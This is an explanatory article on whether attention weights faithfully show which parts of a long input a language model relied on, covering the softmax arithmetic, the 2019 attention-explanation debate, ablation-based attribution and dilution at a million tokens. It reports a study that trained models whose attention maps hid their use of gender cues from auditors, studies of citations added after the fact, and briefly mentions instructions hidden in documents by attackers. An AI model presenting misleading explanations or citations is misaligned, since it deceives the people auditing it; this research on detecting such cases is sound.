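# Attention weights as explanations of what a language model used in a million-token input

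## What do attention weights record, and what would make them an explanation?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once, including the question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or several long novels. Nearly all such models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. For every token it processes, the model computes numbers called attention weights, which set how much each earlier token feeds into the current one.

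Since 2019, researchers have disputed the idea that attention weights record what a model relied on. The weights are easy to draw as a heat map over the text, and many people have read such maps this way. Some of the problems with that reading are visible in the short calculation that produces the weights.

### One head, four tokens

A transformer is a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. A token enters a layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head then matches the current token's query against its own key and the key of every earlier token. The value is the content a token passes on after the matching.

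Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the calculation in its standard form. For a current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length *d*:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A score can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, positive shares that sum to one:

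$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and one more learned matrix stretches the result back to the full width of the token's vector:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

For example, an attention head processing "his" in "Yesterday Ravi lost his", where each word is one token, might give the four tokens scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1. The value vectors in this example have two numbers each, although 64 or 128 is more usual.

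| Token | Score | e^score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (8, 0) | (0.82, 0) |
| Ravi | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.76) |
| lost | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (2, 2) | (0.08, 0.08) |
| his | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |
| Sum | | 26.52 | 1.00 | | (0.90, 0.94) |

On a heat map, "Ravi" would be bright and the other tokens faint. But the 0.76 is a share, so it depends on the other tokens' scores too. If the score of "Yesterday" rose from 1 to 3, the weight on "Ravi" would fall to 0.46, although nothing about "Ravi" had changed. Each additional token also takes some of the weight, because softmax never gives exactly zero. This effect, called dilution, matters much more with a million tokens than with four.

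In the last column, "Yesterday" moves the output slightly further than "Ravi" does, even though its weight is only 0.10, because its value vector is eight times as long. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that reading the weights alone leaves out the size of the vectors they multiply. Strictly, a weight records the proportion in which one head in one layer mixed a value vector with the others.

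### What a position holds by the later layers

The head's output does not replace the token's vector. The layer adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

$$x^{\text{after layer}} = x^{\text{before layer}} + \text{outputs of all heads} + \text{output of the MLP}$$

The other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. At any point, the residual stream is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

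In the earlier example, the stream at "his" already contains material from "Ravi" and "Yesterday" after one layer. If a head twenty layers later puts a weight of 0.9 on that position, the heat map highlights "his", even though the information the head retrieves may be mostly about Ravi. Elhage and colleagues prefer the word "stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they think some of a token's vector is often reserved for information about other tokens.

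In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT, a twelve-layer model from Google, mixes information between positions. They ran 408 short inputs through it, 58 tokens long on average, and calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.

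The position label still has some meaning. A token usually remained the largest contributor to its own vector, though in the last two layers this failed for 30 percent of tokens. With a simple learned transformation, Brunner and colleagues could also recover 93 percent of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. BERT is old and small, and it attends in both directions while today's chat models attend only backward, so the 10.7 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for a current model with a long input. But the mixing itself follows from the architecture, so a line drawn from one word to another in a late layer connects two vectors that each combine information from multiple tokens.

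### Faithful or merely plausible

People use attention maps to find out which parts of the input a model relied on when it produced an answer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* that a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model drew on the supplied text or on what it had learned in training, or which passage mattered if it used the text.

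An attention map is one candidate explanation of what a model used in its input, and it can be good in two very different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, fixed the terms that most of the field now uses for them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worried that people would confuse the two. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

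They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the content-word highlights look more sensible and come with the correct answers, but none of the highlights explain the model's reasoning. So user success doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Human ratings don't show this either, because a rater who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

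Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, so they proposed asking whether it is faithful enough for a given model and task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), keeps their distinction between plausible and faithful explanations and adds that every test of faithfulness is indirect, because nobody can observe the model's decision process. Long inputs probably make it easier to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. A million tokens will nearly always include some passage that looks like the right one, and an attention map that happens to highlight it will look right too.

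### Text that influenced and text that supports

A second confusion is between passages that support a statement and passages that caused the model to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates the two. Whether a source supports a statement depends only on the two texts, while whether it caused the statement depends on the particular model and occasion. That paper traced causes to training data, and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the distinction to text in the prompt. In its example, a model misreads a sentence in its context and then asserts something false. A search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence.

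The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that contains the answer. It replies "Berlin" and cites the document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that the output would be the same if the model had answered from its training and added the citation afterwards, which they call post-rationalization.

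Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how weak the link between a citation and its source can be. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from the model's answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

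On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planting a phrase in a passage made the model switch its citation to that passage in 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of cases. On a set drawn from the web, the rate was 2.9 percent. Without the phrase, it was zero. Wallat and colleagues had reported figures as high as 57 percent, but with a different model and without that control run. Both results come from altered passages, so they don't measure how often everyday citations are unfaithful, but they do show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the passage.

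### Ablation as the yardstick

If influence means cause, the natural test is to remove text and see how the model's output changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influencing an answer if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Researchers call this procedure ablation, and they can also use it to grade any method that scores parts of the input, including attention maps. They divide the input into sources, such as documents or sentences, use the method to score each source, and compare the scores with the effects of actual removals.

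Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry use two measures. The top-*k* drop removes the *k* sources with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the original answer *Y*, given the input *X*, falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ sources})$$

Suppose an input has four passages, A to D, and the model gives its answer with probability 0.80 when all four are present. A method scores them 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Removing A, the highest-scored passage, lowers the probability to 0.06, so the method's top-1 drop is log(0.80/0.06), about 2.59. If removing another method's highest-scored passage lowers the probability only to 0.60, that method's top-1 drop is about 0.29.

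That measure checks only the top of the ranking, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks the rest. It removes random sets of sources and adds up the scores of those that remain. A higher sum predicts that the original answer is still more likely. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the original answer, so 1 means the method ordered every removal correctly and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

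| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| A, C | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 0.10 |

Here the method has the last two rows the wrong way round, and the LDS is 0.8. (A real test would use many more removals.)

Adding up scores assumes that each source contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind heat maps in general but decline to endorse it. It fails when a document gives the same date twice. The answer survives if one mention is removed but not if both are, and no pair of fixed scores fits that pattern. Still, the assumption often works fairly well. In one example from *ContextCite*, two sentences in a context of 98 accounted for nearly all of the effect, and their individual effects roughly added up.

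A low score under ablation doesn't mean that a passage was irrelevant, either. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the page changes nothing, so the page scores near zero even though it is exactly what a person would want for verifying the answer. That score may well be right by the causal standard.

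The main weakness of ablation is that removing pieces of a text can make it unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of the change in output may come from the input being unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) discuss this problem at length in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that inputs with erased or masked tokens often counted as abnormal for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model.

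### Why anyone wants the map

A reader can check an answer based on a ten-page input by reading all of it, but nobody will reread a million tokens to confirm one sentence. A map showing the few paragraphs the model used to write that sentence would make the check possible again. Such a map is needed even more when an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of thousands of documents. If the answer looks wrong, the reader needs to find the line that changed it, and a search for supporting text would miss that line because an instruction doesn't support any claim.

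Ablation could find it, but testing a thousand passages one by one takes a thousand more runs of the model, each on nearly the whole input. The model already computes the attention weights when it generates the answer.

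## What did the "attention is not explanation" dispute settle?

Researchers were treating attention weights as a ready-made explanation well before chat models existed, and in 2019 several groups tested whether they should. Most of the models in those tests were text classifiers, which take in a text and pick a label for it, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The usual design was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that works through the text one word at a time, in both directions, and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight $a_i$, and a final layer $f$ picks the label from the weighted sum:

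$$\hat{y} = f\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big)$$

So each text had just one attention map, whereas a transformer produces one for every head in every layer.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM models to classify reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

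"Attention is not Explanation" ranked words by attention weight and by two other measures. The gradient is how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much the prediction changes when a single word is removed. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.37 means that just over two thirds of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

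| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sports newsgroups (baseball) | 115 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Discharge notes (no diabetes) | 1,858 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Discharge notes (acute anemia) | 2,188 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

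The last column comes from a simpler model in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Agreement is much better there. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement because it mixes information between words before the attention layer weighs them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the ground truth about the model. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words, so the arbitrary order of hundreds of unimportant words can lower it. But that noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too, and on average the τ between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and either one.

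For their other test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The model gave one review a 0.01 chance of being positive, with the original weights highlighting "waste". They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01.

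For most datasets, it was easy to find alternative attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a narrower claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They ignored any earlier mixing of information between tokens. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's predicted label changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

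In the models whose final layer weighed sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the label in about 8 to 12 percent of texts where erasing a random sentence did not. It was rarer for only the random erasure to change the label, so the top weight gave some indication of which sentence mattered. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts neither erasure changed the label, although these models typically weighed ten sentences or fewer. Some of this is due to redundancy. If several sentences in a question are obviously about sport, the model can lose any one of them and still get the topic right.

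Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the model's label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

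The models without such mixing behaved differently. It took far fewer erasures to change the label, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler model and makes mixing the most likely reason for much of the trouble. Attention in these classifiers was usually better than a random ranking but worse than another ranking that took little compute. On the graded view of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, attention would score low but above zero.

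### Another pattern with the same output

The most famous claim of the dispute is that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected this argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the alternatives unsurprising, because an average film review in the data has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to match, and Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each review.

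The four-token example from the previous section shows what is wrong with the inference. There the head gave "Ravi" a weight of 0.76 and "his" a weight of 0.10, and both had the value vector (0, 1). Swapping the two weights leaves the output at exactly (0.90, 0.94), though the heat map would now highlight "his". But the original weight on "Ravi" did affect the output. If "Ravi" is erased and the other three weights are rescaled, the output becomes (3.69, 0.73). Finding different weights that give the same output therefore doesn't show that the original weights contributed nothing.

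Jain and Wallace did establish, more narrowly, that nobody can infer a single attention map from a prediction, because several maps fit the same prediction. For the same reason, nobody can claim that the model had to attend to "waste" to reach its verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued the other side, that attention is *an* explanation, though not *the* explanation.

In transformers this freedom grows with the length of the input. Brunner and colleagues proved it with a count of dimensions. Suppose a head attends to *n* tokens and its value vectors have *d* numbers each. Keeping the output the same puts at most *d* conditions on the weights, and making them sum to one adds another. That leaves

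$$\text{free directions} \ge n - d - 1$$

in which the weights can change without any effect on the output. (Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive.) The four-token example has exactly one such direction, the trade between "Ravi" and "his". With a million tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, there are at least 999,871. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) stresses that this is a real feature of relatively long inputs and not just an abstract possibility.

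Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. In BERT, whose heads use 64-number vectors, effective and ordinary attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, then diverged increasingly up to the tested limit of 128. But effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention. Even with 999,871 free directions, the model used one particular set of weights, and that set may have mattered a great deal.

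### An adversary trained as a whole

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTM classifiers and six of the same datasets. They first fixed every attention weight to the same value to check whether attention was needed at all. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They argued that where equal weights do just as well, altering the weights reveals little about attention as an explanation, so they dropped the two news datasets.

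They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention maps vary without an adversary. The maps stayed similar for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for notes from patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative maps that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less striking.

To meet their own objection, they then trained a complete adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts. Its training minimized

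$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(a_a \,\|\, a_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original model. The first term measures how far apart their predictions are, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training favors different weights. On film reviews, one adversary scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, while its maps differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale that stops at about 0.69. So a trained model can produce very different maps and nearly the same predictions. This supports Jain and Wallace's concern, although the text-by-text search had exaggerated how easy it was.

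In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this classifier too.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
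| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than the ones the simple classifier learned for itself, and the adversary's weights did much worse on every dataset except anemia. Ordinary training therefore put information about the task into the attention weights.

### Useful weights can still mislead

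None of these results shows that an attention map is faithful. The simple classifier shows that the highlighted words are good evidence for the label, but a doctor could mark good evidence for diabetes in a discharge note without knowing how the BiLSTM reached its answer. Eight models that produce the same map may all rely on information that reached the highlighted positions from elsewhere. The equal-weights test measures average performance on a dataset, so it can't show which word mattered in one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

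Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models whose actual attention weights were misleading. Their classifiers used short biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, in data where gender was a useful clue. During training, they penalized the total attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr.". In a BiLSTM, the share of attention on these words fell from 50.3 percent to under 0.01 percent, while accuracy went from 96.4 to 96.7 percent. Accuracy was 93.3 percent when the text had no gender words, so the model was still using them.

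In a similar task, guessing a person's gender from a biography, the BiLSTM still got over 99 percent right after Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero, because the information had already moved to neighboring words. A simpler model that couldn't move information between words offset the pronouns' tiny weights by making their vectors longer. Three graduate students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones.

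These models were trained with a penalty that ordinary models don't have, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary models' attention maps mislead. But it does show that low attention doesn't prove a model ignored something, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use attention maps in an audit.

### What carries over to language models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The longest texts averaged about 2,200 tokens, and most were far shorter. The correlations in Jain and Wallace's table were measured on those models, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers from a language model with dozens of layers.

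The finding that shuffled weights hardly matter generalizes least well. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) repeated such tests on a wider range of tasks. Training and running a model with equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on film reviews, but by 41.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that second task fell to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give.

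The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, in that model, one of the two sentences reached the final layer only through the attention weights, so making the weights equal removed that sentence's influence altogether. The tests on transformers are more relevant. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation model, performance dropped sharply, even when BERT was classifying single texts. Transformers clearly depend heavily on their attention weights, but breaking a model by shuffling all its weights doesn't show that the word with the highest weight on any one attention map was the important one.

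Mixing carries over to transformers and probably gets worse, since a transformer mixes in every layer and a BiLSTM only once, before its attention layer. The possibility of deception also carries over, at least to BERT, where Pruthi and colleagues cut the average attention on gender words from 13.9 percent to 0.01 percent with no loss of accuracy. The old papers settle little else. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judged that the dispute had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

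### Pushing attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya extended the question to models that predict the next token: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. An earlier hypothesis held that function words help a model use its context, so they tested whether more attention to those words would help. They counted articles, prepositions and punctuation marks as function words, and added a constant, δ, to the attention scores of these tokens before softmax in every head and layer.

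With δ at 2, the largest value they tried, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama model. Those are increases of 16 and 24 percent. Predictions did not consistently improve:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant improvement at any distance |
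| OPT-1.3B | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10 to 30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 points at 40 to 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Worse at every δ, by up to 5.0 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than driving it. They think function words matter because of the information their vectors have gathered, not the amount of attention they receive. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. The added attention was small in absolute terms, less than a fifth of a percentage point of a head's attention per word in OPT. It was also the same for every head, including those that didn't use function words. The experiment does show that extra attention on a token doesn't automatically make the token more useful. It doesn't show whether the weights a model computes for itself point to the text it used.

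Dangal and Shakya present their other main piece of evidence as the opposite of what attention would predict, but it seems to fit that prediction. They hid a fact about an invented name among three distractors and checked whether the model ranked the right name first. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and Llama 1B in 58.5 percent. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 81.7 percent in OPT and 89.7 percent in Llama, so the model whose attention fell less also retrieved better, though two models are too few to settle the question either way.

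Dangal and Shakya acknowledge several limits. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so at 40 to 90 tokens the push may have had little effect on the weights. The Llama results use only two random seeds per model, and the largest model has 3.2 billion parameters. No text was longer than 512 tokens, about one two-thousandth of a million-token input.

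## How thin does attention get as the input grows?

The softmax denominator has one term for every token a head can attend to, so a relevant token in a million-token input has almost a million competitors. The simplest case is one token that scores Δ above the other *n* − 1, which all have the same score. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With Δ = 10, each competitor gets about 1/22,000 of the leading token's weight. A thousand competitors together get less than 5% of the leading token's weight, but a million get about 45 times as much as it does.

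| Tokens | Weight when Δ = 10 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

To keep half the attention, a token needs a score lead of ln(*n* − 1), so every tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by another 2.3 points. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a lead of ln((*n* − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) over every competitor guarantees a weight of at least 1 − ε, and that no smaller lead is enough when all the competitors tie.

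In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and showed Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. Accuracy at finding the bug fell sharply as the code grew, which they attribute to dilution. That is plausible, but more code also contains more lines that look like bugs, and accuracy alone can't separate the two causes.

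### A ceiling from bounded scores

Real scores aren't all tied, so it would be useful to have a limit that holds for any pattern of scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove one. Suppose every score lies between a minimum *m* and a maximum *M*, and call the difference δ the spread. A token's numerator is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator is at least $n e^m$. The same argument the other way round gives a floor:

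$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If the spread stays fixed while the input grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Veličković and colleagues also show that the spread has an upper limit in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because continuous layers keep the queries and keys within fixed limits at any input length. So with enough tokens, every weight in every head that attends to the whole input must fall below any given threshold.

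"Enough" tokens can be a very large number, though. At a spread of 20, the upper bound for a million tokens is $e^{20}/10^6$, or about 485. No weight can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) gives a slightly tighter bound, which is the first formula with Δ set to the whole spread. It describes the best case for a single token, where every other token has the minimum score.

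Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models, using about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion one, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. Nakanishi's ceiling turns these spreads into limits on the largest possible weight:

| Spread | Ceiling at 4,000 tokens | Ceiling at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
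| 5.69 (average, Gemma 2B) | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 14.78 (maximum, Gemma 2B) | 0.998 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 32.74 (maximum, Gemma 7B) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So the lemma tightly limits a typical head but barely limits the most selective ones. A head with the average spread could not single out one token in a million, but it did not single one out at 4,000 tokens either. The right-hand column assumes that the spread stays the same at the greater length, though it would probably widen somewhat because a larger sample of scores contains more extreme ones. For independent scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the range grows roughly with the square root of ln *n*. This would widen a spread of 5.69 to about 7.3 and raise the million-token ceiling to only 0.0015.

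### How concentrated trained heads are

Ceilings show what is possible, and the actual distribution of attention is a separate matter. Researchers often summarize it with attention entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the attention and ln *n* when all *n* tokens have equal shares. A value of 2.3 means the attention is about as spread out as an even split among ten tokens.

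By this measure and others, attention in trained heads is often highly concentrated. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) ran Llama-3-8B on 50 samples of Wikipedia text, each 4,000 tokens long, and counted how many keys it took to account for 75 percent of the last token's attention. A small number was usually enough, especially in the deeper layers, while the first layer spread its attention most widely. On 1,000-token samples, entropy was low in every layer and fell considerably after the first. *You Only Index Once* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a longer input, where 2,048 selected tokens, one in 16, held roughly 80 percent of the attention.

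Both counts come from inputs far shorter than a million tokens, and they don't show whether the number of tokens that hold most of the attention stays fixed or grows in proportion to the input. At a million tokens, that number would still be 2,048 if it stays fixed, but 62,500 if it grows in proportion. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* includes a million-token test, but it measured whether the model could find a sentence, not how its attention was spread. Some of the concentrated attention also goes to attention sinks, tokens that carry little content, so both counts overstate how much attention lands on relevant text.

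The number of keys a model needs also depends on the task. *Exploiting Sparsity* limited each head to its highest-scoring keys and measured how many the model needed to keep 95 percent of its normal performance on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Finding one planted sentence took 0.001 percent of the keys, or about one key at 128,000 tokens. Answering questions took 0.23 percent, and counting words took 8.87 percent, or more than 11,000 keys at the same length. For a task like word counting, an attention map that shows only the few highest-weighted tokens would leave out most of the tokens the model needed.

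Training seems to counteract dilution somewhat. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested, up to 8,192 tokens. However, low entropy isn't a reliable sign of success. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with small design differences and found that higher entropy went with better long-context performance. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which measured entropy at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, notes that low entropy doesn't show that the attended positions are relevant.

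Entropy can also be close to its maximum even when one token has far more weight than any other. In the opening example with a million tokens and Δ = 10, the leading token has 22,000 times the weight of any other, yet the entropy is 13.6 and the maximum is 13.8.

### Close competitors

The top-scoring token's share of attention depends less on how many other tokens there are than on how close their scores are to its own. A thousand tokens that score 3 points below the top token together take slightly more attention than a million that score 10 points below it, because 1,000 × e⁻³ is about 50 and 1,000,000 × e⁻¹⁰ is about 45. A long document on one subject could easily contain a thousand tokens that resemble the relevant ones.

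Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested this with questions whose answer was in a single gold document. They filled the rest of the input with distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. Easy distractors repeated a filler sentence about green grass and blue sky. Hard ones were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer. Suppose there are *N* distractors, each as long as the gold document, and a fraction *p* of them are hard. If the gold document leads the easy ones by Δₑ and the hard ones by Δₕ, its total attention is

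$$a_{\text{gold}} = \frac{1}{1 + N\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

The paper illustrates the effect with 100 distractors and scores of 9 for the gold document, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. The gold document gets 0.97 of the attention when all the distractors are easy, and 0.21 when ten of them are hard. This fall of 76 percentage points matches the paper's headline figure, a 76 percent drop in attention from 10 percent hard distractors, so the headline figure appears to come from a worked example rather than a measurement on a model.

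Gao and colleagues measured the gold document's lead over distractors in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 1 to 2 percent of heads that attend most to the gold document. At 128,000 tokens, many attention weights were too small for the computer's number format, so they compared scores instead. The gold document led easy distractors by about 7 to 10 points and hard ones by only 2 to 3. On average, one token in a hard distractor added as much to the softmax denominator as 340 tokens of filler.

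An input of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand such passages. The second column below gives the formula's result for that number and the midpoints of the measured leads, 8.5 and 2.5. The third column gives the model's measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Hard distractors | Calculated attention on the gold document | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
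| 1% | 0.49 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

Accuracy dropped by 14.5 points with the first tenth of hard distractors and by only 10.5 more with the other nine tenths, a pattern the formula predicts. At 4,000 tokens, where a tenth of the distractors is only about three passages, the first tenth did not lower accuracy (89.0 percent before and 89.5 after).

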